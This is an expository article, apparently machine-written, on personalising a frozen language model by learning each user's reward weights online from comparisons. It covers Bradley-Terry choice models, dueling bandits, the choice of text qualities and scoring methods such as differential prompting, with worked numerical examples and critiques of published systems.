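# Personalising a frozen language model by learning each user's reward function online

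## What it means to personalise a model without changing it

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of stored numbers called parameters. A company sets these numbers during training and then serves the same model to everybody, but users want different things. If two people ask how to descale a kettle, one may want only two lines of instructions, while the other would like the same two lines with a friendly word around them. Personalisation means trying to give each user the reply that suits them.

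The direct way to personalise a model is to retrain its parameters for each person. The alternative is to keep the model frozen, with its parameters unchanged throughout personalisation, and learn a much smaller reward function for each user. This function assigns a number to each reply, and a higher number should mean a reply that the user likes better. The system estimates the function from the user's reactions and uses it to steer what the frozen model writes. This is online learning because the system updates its estimate after each reaction, while the person is using it, rather than in a single training run beforehand.

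### One reward function for everybody

Companies already use reward functions to make assistants, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version. Paid labellers saw an opening passage with four continuations and picked the best. The team fitted a reward model to these picks, then trained the language model to write text that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They used 5,000 comparisons to make text more cheerful or more descriptive, and 60,000 for summaries. Datasets have since grown, and the eight reward models of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) learned from 26 million pairs of replies.

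All these judgments are used to fit a single reward function. When Ziegler and his co-authors labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers on cheerfulness only 38% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Some of that disagreement is carelessness and some is presumably taste, but a single reward function cannot separate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard method assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. If half the labellers like short replies and the other half like long ones just as strongly, the best single weight on length is zero, so training doesn't push the model towards either, even though every labeller cared about length.

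### Why not a model for each user

The first obstacle to repeating the whole procedure for each person is the amount of data it needs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model instead of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not. The larger model's labels never contradicted one another, so real people would, if anything, have to supply more comparisons. Someone who makes five choices a day would need over a year to reach 2,000.

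Changing the model for each user also takes computing resources, though storage is a smaller problem than it can look. The usual way to avoid storing a full copy of the model for each user is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that plugs into a shared model. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, put one common kind at 4.19 million parameters per person, or 8.60 GB for 1,024 users, and *User as Engram* (2026) gives 14.2 TB for a million users. But 14 TB fits on a few disks. *SPRInG* (2026), with adapters of about 6 to 12 MB each, calls this sort of storage practical at scale, and that seems right. The heavier burdens are a training run for every user and the need for access to the model's parameters. A developer who rents a proprietary model often has no such access, which is one reason why Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing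 Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, leave the model unchanged.

There is also evidence that users share most of what a personal adapter learns. Sui and her co-authors took 32 directions of change from one group of users' adapters, under 1% of the available dimensions, and found that these covered 54% to 68% of the change (by squared size) in other users' adapters. They then built a system in which each person has eight numbers of their own and everything else is shared. It needs about 151 MB for 1,024 users, and it beat private adapters on all 12 measures across six tasks. It learns from records of a user's past behaviour rather than from comparisons, and it works inside the network, so it does not suit a rented model. The same split between shared and personal parts still applies to a system that learns from comparisons and works outside the network.

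### Once round the loop

When the user types a prompt, x, the frozen model writes several candidate replies. The system then gives each candidate y a list of quality scores, φ(x, y), where a quality is any measurable property of a text, such as brevity, warmth or formality. It combines these scores with its current estimate of the user weights, w, which show how much more or less of each quality this user wants. It displays the best candidate, or two candidates side by side.

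The user may pick one of the two replies, give a thumbs up or down, rate a reply, rewrite a sentence or complain. An update step treats this feedback as a signal and shifts the reward weights towards values that make that signal more likely. The new weights then guide the next reply. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop around a frozen model, with a small neural network in place of the weights and GPT-4o in place of the user. Many systems, including T-POP, apply the reward while the model is still choosing its words rather than after it has finished the candidate replies, a technique called reward-guided decoding.

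All users share the same frozen model, scorer, rule for choosing what to display and update formula. They also share the same starting weights, which *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns from earlier users. Only the current weights, w, and a record of their remaining uncertainty are specific to each user. With eight qualities, that means eight weights plus 36 numbers for the uncertainty of each weight and each pair of weights, which together take up less than 200 bytes.

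### From weights to choices

In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … ,

with one term per quality. Take a user whose true weights are 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth. Reply A is brief and not warm, with scores (1, 0). Reply B is warm and not brief, with scores (0, 1). A is worth 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 to this user and B is worth 0.5.

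The system never sees those rewards. It sees choices, and it needs an assumption about how rewards produce them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The difference is 1, so the user picks A with probability 0.73. The other 27 times out of 100, the same person, with the same taste, picks B, perhaps because they read carelessly or because B had some merit that neither score captures. Users could give marks out of ten instead, but Ziegler and his co-authors found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks, and that comparisons were almost as useful on artificial tasks.

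Substituting the weighted sum into the formula leaves only the difference between the two lists of scores: P = σ(w·[φ(A) − φ(B)]), where σ is the logistic function. Learning the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as Liu and colleagues note, and it can recover only what affects those differences. If A and B are equally formal, the choice between them gives no information about the user's weight on formality. For brevity and warmth, the choice depends only on the difference between the two weights. A user with weights 3.0 and 2.0 would also pick A with probability 0.73, so repeating the comparison could not distinguish this user from the first. Comparing A with a third reply, C, that is neither brief nor warm would distinguish them, because the first user prefers A to C with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.95.

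The larger a user's weights are overall, the more consistently that user chooses. Doubling the first user's weights to 3.0 and 1.0 keeps the balance between brevity and warmth the same but raises the chance of picking A to 0.88. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues survey also multiply the reward by a separate number for the annotator's reliability. This gains nothing for one user on their own, because reliability and weights enter the formula only as a product, so the data can't distinguish a user with strong preferences from one who judges carefully.

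### Regret and win rate

When a user is new, the system has no record of them, which is called a cold start. It can show the option that looks best under the starting weights, or a less certain one to learn more. This is a bandit problem. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes bandits as problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, observes noisy feedback and has to balance exploring uncertain actions against exploiting good ones. In a dueling bandit, the system shows two options each time and sees only which one the user prefers.

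Regret is the total reward a system loses over all rounds by showing replies other than the user's best available one. Suppose that every prompt yields one reply like A, one like B and nothing better. For our user, showing A alone adds no regret and showing B alone adds 1. Showing both adds 0.5 if we average over the pair, so twenty rounds of comparison add up to a regret of 10. A system that never stopped asking would keep adding 0.5 per round. One that settled on B after a single unlucky choice, which has a 27% chance of happening, would add 1 per round. Jin and colleagues measure regret against the best action that the user's permissions allow, so a system that may not consult someone's old messages adds no regret by not consulting them.

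Computing regret requires the true weights, which are known only in theory and in simulations. With real people, researchers mostly report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the personalised reply is preferred to a stated baseline reply. Even a system that knows a user's weights perfectly can have a win rate well below 100%. If the baseline is always B, such a system always shows A to our user and wins 73% of the time. The win rate also depends on how good the baseline is.

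### Where the parts come from

Bradley and Terry published their statistical model in 1952, and Yue and Joachims posed the dueling bandit problem in 2009 as a way to tune search engines. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues learned reward functions from actively chosen comparisons in robotics, and Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents in simulated environments. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, using the learned reward to change the model's parameters. A reward can also steer a model without changing it. In best-of-n sampling, which Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020, the model writes n replies and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The rewards in that early work represented the preferences of people in general. Between 2024 and 2026, several methods adapted steering at the time of use to individual users. Qu and colleagues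 combined this approach with the dueling bandit. Jin and colleagues use a different bandit for AI agents, which tries one action at a time and learns from a score for that action alone. They personalise the agent's choice of whether to consult memory, call a tool or ask a question.

### A lasting taste or one good reply

Published results on personalisation measure two different achievements. One is finding the best reply to a single question, as in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). The system generates a fixed pool of 20 replies to a question such as what to cook for dinner, shows the user pairs from the pool, and picks a winner from their choices. People choosing by their own taste preferred the winner to the model's default reply 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. A random reply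 from the pool beat the default only 44% of the time, so the gain comes from the choosing. But the system starts each question with no record of the user's preferences.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) test whether a person's taste stays the same from one prompt to another. They learned weights for each of 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons, then tested those weights on 15 other prompts. The personalised reply won 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%).

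Win rates are a poor basis for ranking these two systems. To pick a dinner, the system only has to get the top of a list of 20 right. The weights behind the list can be badly wrong, and here they almost have to be, because ten either-or answers cannot determine 64 weights, one for each coordinate of a text embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning). Pădurean and colleagues also gain speed by treating every answer as free of error, which they defend for short sessions in which people know what they want. That is reasonable for such sessions but would be risky over months of use, since one careless click can rule out the user's true weights, and under the Bradley-Terry model our user picks the lesser reply more than a quarter of the time. The dinner system also uses its ten comparisons for a single choice and needs new ones for the next question, whereas fifteen comparisons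 that reveal a lasting taste can be used for every later prompt, as long as the taste holds and the qualities still describe it.

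## Which qualities of text the reward should cover

A user's weights can describe their taste only in terms of the qualities on the list. If the list contains only brevity and warmth, each user is represented by two numbers, and two people who differ only in how much they enjoy jokes get the same two numbers. The designer has to choose the list before the first user arrives, and no amount of user feedback can correct a bad list.

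### What makes a quality useful

The reward should cover qualities on which users' preferences differ. Nearly everyone wants a correct answer, so a personal weight on correctness would come out much the same for each user, and the feedback spent on learning it would be wasted. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the five attributes of HelpSteer2, a rating dataset that covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Drift also has its own pool of 41 attributes, seven of which it uses to write replies. The HelpSteer2 attributes predicted individuals' choices less well than the full pool, and less well even than five attributes from it. I suspect this is because hardly anybody wants less help, correctness or coherence, which leaves only complexity and verbosity to tell people apart.

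Average effects are a poor guide to whether people differ. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember the way someone likes to be answered, collects older studies in which making a chatbot chattier or more informal made no overall difference to people's ratings. That could mean nobody minds the change, or that likes and dislikes cancel out, as they did among the labellers who disagreed about length. The reward should include a separate weight for warmth for each user only in the second case.

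The model also has to be able to produce replies that differ in the quality. When two replies have the same amount of it, a user's choice between them can't show whether the user likes it, and even a perfectly known weight can't help choose among candidates that are all equal in it. A model's default replies tend to be alike in many ways at once. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to learning differing preferences at all, and its dataset uses candidates deliberately sampled to differ from one another.

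Random errors in scoring a quality also weaken its measured link to the user's choices, which pulls its estimated weight towards zero. "Insight" may matter a great deal to a user, but it can still be unusable if a scorer gives the same reply a 2 today and a 4 tomorrow.

Finally, a quality should not be a near copy of another one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model propose lists of qualities for four kinds of choice and measured how independent the qualities were, from 0 (wholly predictable from the others) to 1 (unrelated to them). The qualities averaged 0.90 for wines, 0.88 for moral dilemmas and 0.84 for films, but the fifteen for chatbot replies (conciseness, structure, clarity, depth and so on) averaged only 0.54, so the other fourteen predict nearly half of the variation in a typical one. If every brief reply is also direct, the user's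 choices determine only the sum of the two weights, and 1.5 on brevity and 0 on directness fits exactly as well as the reverse. This matters once the model writes a reply that is brief but evasive, because the two sets of weights score it differently.

### Writing the list by hand

The simplest way to choose the qualities is for a designer to list them by hand. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses five areas (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness) with five qualities in each. The style qualities, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. Such a list takes little effort to make and anyone can read it, but it leaves out any quality the designer didn't think of.

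Users may not be able to list the qualities they care about. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool that finds style controls automatically, is based on the observation that a writer may not know in advance that they want a message to be less deferential, but may realise it when they see the control. This is a reason to draw the list from examples of text, where the differences are already visible.

### FaST: a list drawn from a questionnaire

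*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several ready-made replies. Every user picks a favourite reply to each question. The procedure has four steps.

1. GPT-4o reads the questions and replies, without anybody's choices, and proposes 20 qualities. For each it writes a description and says what the lowest and highest scores mean.
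2. A small language model scores every reply from 1 to 5 on every quality.
3. For each user, the system fits one weight per quality. The chance of picking reply r out of K replies is e^(w·φ(r)) divided by the sum of e^(w·φ) over all K, which is the Bradley-Terry model when K is 2. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no false optima for the search to get stuck in.
4. The system samples new replies, ranks them with the learned reward, trains the generator on the ranking and repeats.

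The fourth step changes the generator's parameters separately for each user, so a system with a frozen model can use only the reward model from the first three steps.

Thonet and colleagues built two datasets in which GPT-4o plays the users. In one, ten fantasy characters choose among three actions in 129 situations. In the other, called ELIP, eight users choose among four answers to each of 100 everyday questions. Each ELIP user has a different combination of three tastes: childlike or expert, concise or detailed, and funny or impersonal. After training on 64 choices per character and 50 per ELIP user, their reward model picked the right option on new questions 69.4% of the time for the characters and 75.3% for the ELIP users, against 33% and 25% for guessing. A conventional reward model, with all its parameters trained on the same choices, reached 63.9% and 72.0%, although it fitted its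 training data almost perfectly (96% or more). An older method that used the same twenty qualities came second on both datasets, so the list of qualities explains much of the advantage. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the conventional model took about 50 minutes on a specialised chip.

Half of the ELIP users want concise answers and half want detailed ones, yet surprisingly, none of the twenty qualities on the list is length or brevity. The nearest is "precision", described as how precise and detailed the explanation is. Others, such as "biological focus" and "mechanical focus", look more like descriptions of the questions than of users' tastes. GPT-4o was good at identifying how the replies differed, but that isn't quite the same as identifying what people would disagree about.

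For written replies, the result relevant to a frozen model is that of the best-of-n variant, which chooses from ten samples. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it beat unpersonalised replies 64% of the time, compared with 77% to 78% for the tuned generators. Showing the frozen model all the user's past choices and asking it to describe the user before answering won 75% of the time, though this method was bad at predicting choices. A plausible reason for best-of-n's lower score is that it can only choose from the candidates it has. If none of the ten is childlike and funny, no reward function can select one that is.

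### EXACT: a few attributes from a large pool

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) starts with a hand-made pool of 42 attributes, including Concise, Humor, Pessimistic, Conspiracy and Sycophant, and uses only three at a time. The generator stays frozen. Each attribute is a word added to the prompt and is either on or off, with no weight.

The method first works through the user's past comparisons. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, it looks for the set of attributes A with the highest value of

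log π(y₁ | x, A) − log π(y₂ | x, A),

where π is the probability that the frozen model gives to a reply after reading the prompt with those words added. It takes the single best attribute, then the one that adds most to it, then a third. This greedy search tests 123 candidate sets instead of all 11,480 triples, and in a check against the full search it reached 90% to 97% of the best possible value. The system stores the three attributes next to the prompt. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the most similar stored prompt, by comparing embeddings, and adds that prompt's three attributes to the new one. A new comparison simply adds another entry to the store.

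Yu and colleagues tested this on two datasets, using three small open models. PRISM, from 2024, contains about 1,500 people's choices among model replies, with roughly 20 comparisons per person. The other dataset, from 2020, contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They kept a fifth of each person's comparisons for testing.

| Method | PRISM, accuracy | Summaries, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
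| EXACT | 66–67% | 60–66% |
| Drift (weights fitted to all of a user's comparisons) | 56–61% | 56–59% |
| Past choices placed in the prompt | 55–59% | 54–64% |
| Reward model trained for each user | 50–59% | 54–61% |

On the summaries, EXACT's replies also beat those of the unpersonalised model 72% to 78% of the time, according to a Gemini model that had read the user's past choices. Drift's replies beat them 66% to 69% of the time.

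I would treat the accuracies as encouraging but not conclusive. Each PRISM result comes from three draws of ten users, with about four test comparisons per user, or about 40 per draw. With so few comparisons, an accuracy of 66% should vary by around seven points between draws by chance alone. Yu and colleagues report a spread of one point or less, which is hard to reconcile with samples of that size.

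The method also relies on single clicks. An attribute unrelated to the user's taste still favours the chosen reply half the time, so about 21 of 42 irrelevant attributes would seem to explain any one choice. The search takes the three with the largest effect. For one user Yu and colleagues describe, the ten test prompts drew on only two stored comparisons between them. If one of those had been a careless choice, about half of the replies would have followed the wrong attributes.

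### One quality too few, or too many

Suppose the user from before, with weights of 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, also likes worked examples, with a weight of 2.0, but the reward doesn't cover them. Reply C was neither brief nor warm, and reply D is the same except that it contains a worked example. Both get the scores (0, 0), so the system predicts an even chance between them whatever the weights are. The user actually picks D 88% of the time, but the system would learn nothing from even a thousand such choices because the two replies have the same scores.

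The problem can get worse because examples make a reply longer. If the user compares D, whose true value is 2.0, with the brief reply A, whose true value is 1.5, they pick D 62% of the time. A system that models only brevity and warmth can fit this preference only by inferring that the user dislikes brevity. If most of its comparisons are of this kind, the estimated weight on brevity approaches −0.5 when the true value is +1.5. The system will then pad this person's thank-you notes, which don't need examples. Adding worked examples to the list as a third quality fixes both problems.

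Each quality added to the reward makes its predictions less certain, because each weight has its own error. Suppose the feedback so far leaves every weight uncertain by 0.5, independently of the others. If two replies differ by one point on each of two qualities, the predicted difference in reward is uncertain by about 0.7. With eight qualities, it is uncertain by 1.4, which is more than the whole difference between A and B. Getting back to 0.7 takes four times as many comparisons. In general, the feedback needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of qualities, unless good starting weights already indicate that most of them hardly matter.

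The system could instead pick a few qualities per user from a large pool, but picking them also uses up evidence. With 16 comparisons, an irrelevant quality has about a 4% chance of matching the user's choice in at least 12. In a pool of 42 irrelevant qualities, one or two would match that often on average.

Short lists of qualities do well in experiments. When Thonet and colleagues asked for 40 qualities instead of 20, accuracy on new questions did not change (69.3% and 75.3%) and only the fit to the training data improved. Yu and colleagues gained a little by going from one attribute to five and almost nothing after that. Kim and colleagues lost only a little accuracy when they cut 40 attributes to 10, though the loss was larger for PRISM's real people than for simulated ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that gains levelled off beyond about six learned dimensions. I would start with about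 ten well-chosen qualities, erring slightly on the long side because the simulated users in these tests are probably simpler than real people.

### Tastes that change with the task

Many people like short emails and long explanations. If such a user's weight on brevity is 1.5 for emails and −1.5 for explanations, and the two tasks come up equally often, a single weight shared by both tasks settles near zero. The system then serves the user badly on both.

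How often real users' preferences change with the prompt is less clear than it looks. Yu and colleagues show users who appear to contradict themselves, such as one who preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam tips. But a user who picks the reply they like less 27% of the time will seem to reverse their preference in 39% of pairs of comparisons, even if their taste never changes. Removing retrieval from EXACT gives better evidence. When it used a single set of attributes for every prompt, its accuracy on the summaries fell from 61–66% to 54–57%.

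One remedy is to keep separate weights for each context. This is simple but needs a lot of data, since eight qualities and six kinds of task make 48 weights, and thirty comparisons leave only five per task. A version that needs less data gives the user one general set of weights plus a correction for each task, which starts at zero and changes only when there is strong evidence for it. EXACT divides contexts much more finely, with practically one per past prompt.

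The other remedy is to define the quality on the prompt and the reply together. For example, a designer could add a quality called "brevity in an email", which equals the brevity score if the prompt asks for an email and zero otherwise. With a weight of −1.5 on plain brevity and 3.0 on the new quality, the total weight on brevity is −1.5 for explanations and +1.5 for emails. This requires one extra weight. The quality must involve the reply, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out when replies are compared. A designer could also ask the scorer whether the reply's length suits the task. That needs only one weight, but it uses the scorer's judgment of the right length instead of the user's.

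Some of these shifts are common to most people, so a system doesn't need to learn them from each user's clicks. In a study that *Why Bother Me Again?* cites, participants set empathy highest for conversations about wellbeing and lowest for coding. A system could build that pattern into everyone's starting weights and learn only how each user departs from it. Other shifts don't show in the prompt. Readers new to a topic found plain-language summaries of research easier and more valuable, while readers who knew the topic rated all versions about the same. The same person can be new to tax law and an expert on bees. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that a user may want different replies when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. The question could be worded identically in both cases, and then neither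 remedy helps unless the system knows more about the situation.

### Tastes with a best amount

A weighted sum can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of a quality. If the weight on warmth is positive, a warmer reply always scores higher, other things being equal. But the person with the kettle wanted only a little friendliness around the instructions, and some participants in the empathy study found the empathy padded or fake.

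Suppose warmth is scored from 0 (none) through 1 (a friendly word) to 3 (gushing), and a score of φ is truly worth 2φ − φ² to the user. The four levels are then worth 0, 1, 0 and −3. If the system has so far compared only levels 0 and 1, the user chooses the warmer reply 73% of the time, which a linear reward with a weight of 1.0 fits perfectly. That reward predicts that gushing is worth 3, so the system searches for gushing replies. Steering makes this kind of error likely because it searches for replies with extreme scores.

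Adding the square of the score to the list as a separate quality fixes this. The reward becomes uφ − vφ², which peaks at φ = u/(2v), here at 1. It is still a weighted sum, so the learning method stays the same. However, the system must learn a second weight for that quality, and it needs comparisons on both sides of the peak to locate the peak.

An alternative that *PAL* (2024) takes from the psychologist Coombs is the ideal point model. Each user has a preferred position a in the space of qualities and likes replies better the closer they are to it. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the difference between two replies is

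r(A) − r(B) = 2a·[φ(A) − φ(B)] − (‖φ(A)‖² − ‖φ(B)‖²).

The last part can be computed from the scores alone, so the system only has to learn a, which is one number per quality instead of two. This saving depends on assuming that the user is equally strict about every quality. The reward function still assigns an ideal level of formality to a user who doesn't care about it, and lowers the estimated reward whenever a reply misses that level. For a list of ten qualities, it seems better to use squared terms only for the two or three where too much is a real risk, such as length and warmth.

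### Named or unnamed dimensions

The reward can be computed without naming any of the qualities. Pădurean and colleagues use embedding coordinates and Qu and colleagues use a neural network, both without named qualities, though Pădurean and colleagues also ran one simulation with two named dimensions for food, spiciness and how plant-based the dish is. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a network on comparisons from many people, each labelled with the person who made it. The network learns a shared set of dimensions together with each person's weights on them. For a new user, the system keeps the dimensions fixed and fits only the weights.

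Dimensions learned from people's disagreements can capture qualities that no designer thought of, but learning them takes many raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new users. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows, but if that number is fixed, the bound cannot fall below a certain level, however many comparisons each rater makes.

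Using only named dimensions did not seem to reduce accuracy in a test by Wojtowicz and colleagues, although it rules out every direction that lacks a tidy description. About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. The language model had found ten named dimensions for each domain. Weights on these predicted new choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than weights on ten random directions, and at least as well as weights on the ten directions along which the options varied most. Chatbot replies were not tested with people in this way, and their fifteen named dimensions cover only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, against 15% to 17% in the other domains. This doesn't worry me much, because the comparison mixed replies to different prompts, so much of the variation must come from subject matter.

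Naming the qualities lets people inspect a profile and object to it. Kim and colleagues could see that one PRISM user, who used chatbots only to learn a language, scored 1.46 on "concise" and below −1 on "old-fashioned" and "proverb". Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people what the system had inferred after each choice and let them correct it. Letting them reset each inference on a five-level scale improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films, with most of the benefit after the first few choices. Letting them only keep or delete an inference added 4.5 points for dilemmas and nothing for films, yet the film group clearly preferred the edited profile. A profile that someone has approved is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

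Names can be added afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal activity into many thousands of features and has GPT-4o describe the texts that activate each one. Feature 60427, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. These descriptions are guesses about what a feature does, so a user who corrects one may not be correcting what drives the reward.

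When user weights are unnamed, it is also easy to miss that they have no effect. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several trained methods, including the one by Shenfeld and colleagues, by giving each user someone else's fitted parameters. The selected replies' overlap with a reference text changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap may well miss differences in tone, and named weights could fail the same test. But the test takes almost no extra work, and a system that has learned only what users like in general will fail it.

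I prefer named qualities, with room for one unnamed quality. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) took this approach to driving. It kept the hand-written features and trained a small network on one person's choices to supply a single extra feature. For most people, the extra feature was a mixture of speed, heading and avoiding collisions. In a writing assistant, the same method might learn that a user wants worked examples. If a designer noticed this in enough users, they could add it to the named qualities.

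## How a text is scored on each quality

A program has to compute the quality scores, φ(x, y), from each reply, and its mistakes distort what the system learns about the user. If the scorer gives long replies high marks for warmth, a user who likes warmth will look like one who likes length.

### Four ways to produce a score

Counting is the scoring method that takes the least computation. A program can find the length of a reply exactly and almost instantly, and its reading level nearly as fast. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text as 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word comes out at about grade 8. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the grade unchanged.

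Warmth has no such formula, but a designer can describe it to a language model and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. Ratings of the same response can vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response, and at least one in five differed from the most common rating. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, as Thonet and colleagues do, breaks most of the ties.

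The model can instead judge which of two replies has more of a quality. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models this way on 87 qualities and 50,013 pairs of replies, with each pair shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. Comparing every pair of ten candidate replies on eight qualities, in both orders, would take 720 calls, while rating each reply separately would take 80. Comparisons therefore suit the two replies a user has just chosen between, but separate ratings are more practical for a larger pool.

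A multi-attribute reward model learns from rated examples instead of a description. People rate thousands of replies on each quality, and the model learns to predict a reply's ratings on all the qualities in one pass. HelpSteer2, which has ratings for five attributes, can be used to train such a model. The model takes little compute to run, but each new quality needs a new round of human ratings.

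The remaining method measures how much more probable a reply becomes when the prompt asks for the quality.

| Method | Input | Output | Cost for one reply and eight qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count | Reply | Exact number | Almost nothing |
| Rating by a language model | Prompt, reply, description of the quality | Mark from 1 to 5 | Eight short calls |
| Trained reward model | Prompt, reply | Fixed set of marks | One pass, after thousands of human ratings |
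| Change in probability | Prompt, reply, instruction naming the quality | Positive or negative number | Nine passes of a small model |

### Differential prompting

Kim and colleagues use this last method in Drift and call it differential prompting. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole reply. Drift computes it twice, once with a plain instruction, s₀, such as "You are an AI assistant", and once with an instruction that names the attribute, sᵢ, such as "You are an empathetic AI assistant". The score is the difference:

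φᵢ(x, y) = log p(y | x, sᵢ) − log p(y | x, s₀).

The justification comes from RLHF. If r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best possible result of training a model π is a model π* with

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β[log π*(y | x) − log π(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

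The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Up to that term, the reward for empathy could therefore be recovered by comparing the probabilities of a model trained for empathy with those of the original model. Training a model for each of 41 attributes would cost too much, so Kim and colleagues instead give the original model an instruction for each attribute. This assumes that an instruction can stand in for training. They acknowledge that it may fail to capture some attributes and that a scorer trained on purpose-made data could be more precise.

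Suppose a reply of 80 tokens has a log-probability of −112 under the empathetic instruction and −120 under the plain one. Its score is −112 − (−120) = +8. The reply is therefore e⁸, or about 3,000, times more probable under the empathetic instruction. The gain is 0.1 per token, so each token is about 10% more probable on average.

The total grows with length. A reply of 400 tokens that gains 0.03 per token scores +12 and beats the first reply, although it is much less empathetic sentence by sentence. A system using totals could then satisfy a taste for empathy by writing more. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.1 and 0.03, which ranks the two replies correctly. But the average can mislead too. If a reply's whole gain of 8 comes from a kind opening sentence, it scores 0.1 at 80 tokens and 0.02 at 400, though a reader might find both versions equally kind. A reasonable compromise is to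 use the average and add length as a separate quality. Drift's published formula uses the total. The published settings include a text length of 500, presumably a cut-off, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

Differential prompting needs a model that provides the probability of text it did not generate, and many rented models don't. Kim and colleagues score with small open models of one or two billion parameters. Adding an attribute takes a one-sentence instruction and one more pass through the model per reply.

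### How Drift fits the weights

For each past comparison, Drift subtracts the rejected reply's scores from the preferred reply's scores. It sums these differences into a vector D, which has one entry per attribute. Drift then chooses the weights w that maximise w·D, with the length of w fixed at 1 because otherwise scaling up the weights could increase w·D without limit.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a quadratic program, but it has a one-line solution. The product w·D equals the length of D times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when w points the same way as D:

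w = D / ‖D‖.

The weights are the normalised sum of the score differences. They are easy to update because each new comparison adds one more difference to D. But apart from the common normalisation, each attribute's weight depends only on its own total, which causes three problems.

The formula gives extra influence to attributes with large scores. If one attribute's scores are ten times larger for no good reason, its entry in D is also ten times larger. The reward multiplies the weight by the score, so that attribute's contribution grows a hundredfold relative to the others. In logistic regression (without a prior), the weight would be ten times smaller and the predictions would stay the same. An instruction to write in proverbs probably changes a text's probability more than an instruction to be modest, which could partly explain why "old-fashioned" and "proverb" stood out for the language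 learner in PRISM.

Drift also ignores correlation between attributes. Suppose brevity and directness have a correlation of 0.8 and equal spread, and a user chooses purely by brevity. The preferred replies will also tend to be more direct, by 0.8 times as much as they are briefer, so D is proportional to (1, 0.8) and the weights come out as 0.78 and 0.62. If the true weight on brevity is 1, a reply that is one point briefer but one point less direct should be worth one point to this user, but Drift's weights give it 0.16.

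Finally, fixing the length of w discards information about how consistently the user chooses. The vector has the same length after three hasty choices as after 500 careful ones. This doesn't affect accuracy, because the predicted winner depends only on the direction of w, but it means the weights can't be used to estimate how certain a prediction is.

Kim and colleagues tested Drift on two datasets, Perspective and PRISM. For the synthetic Perspective dataset, GPT-4 scored answers from the viewpoint of ten invented personas, with an average of 7,645 examples per persona. Drift predicted preferences better from 50 examples than a conventional reward model did from 500. Its accuracy rose quickly up to 100 examples and then levelled off. From PRISM, they took six people with more than 50 pairs each and trained on 10 to 40 pairs. On this data, conventional reward models did little better than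 guessing, while Drift stayed clearly above chance.

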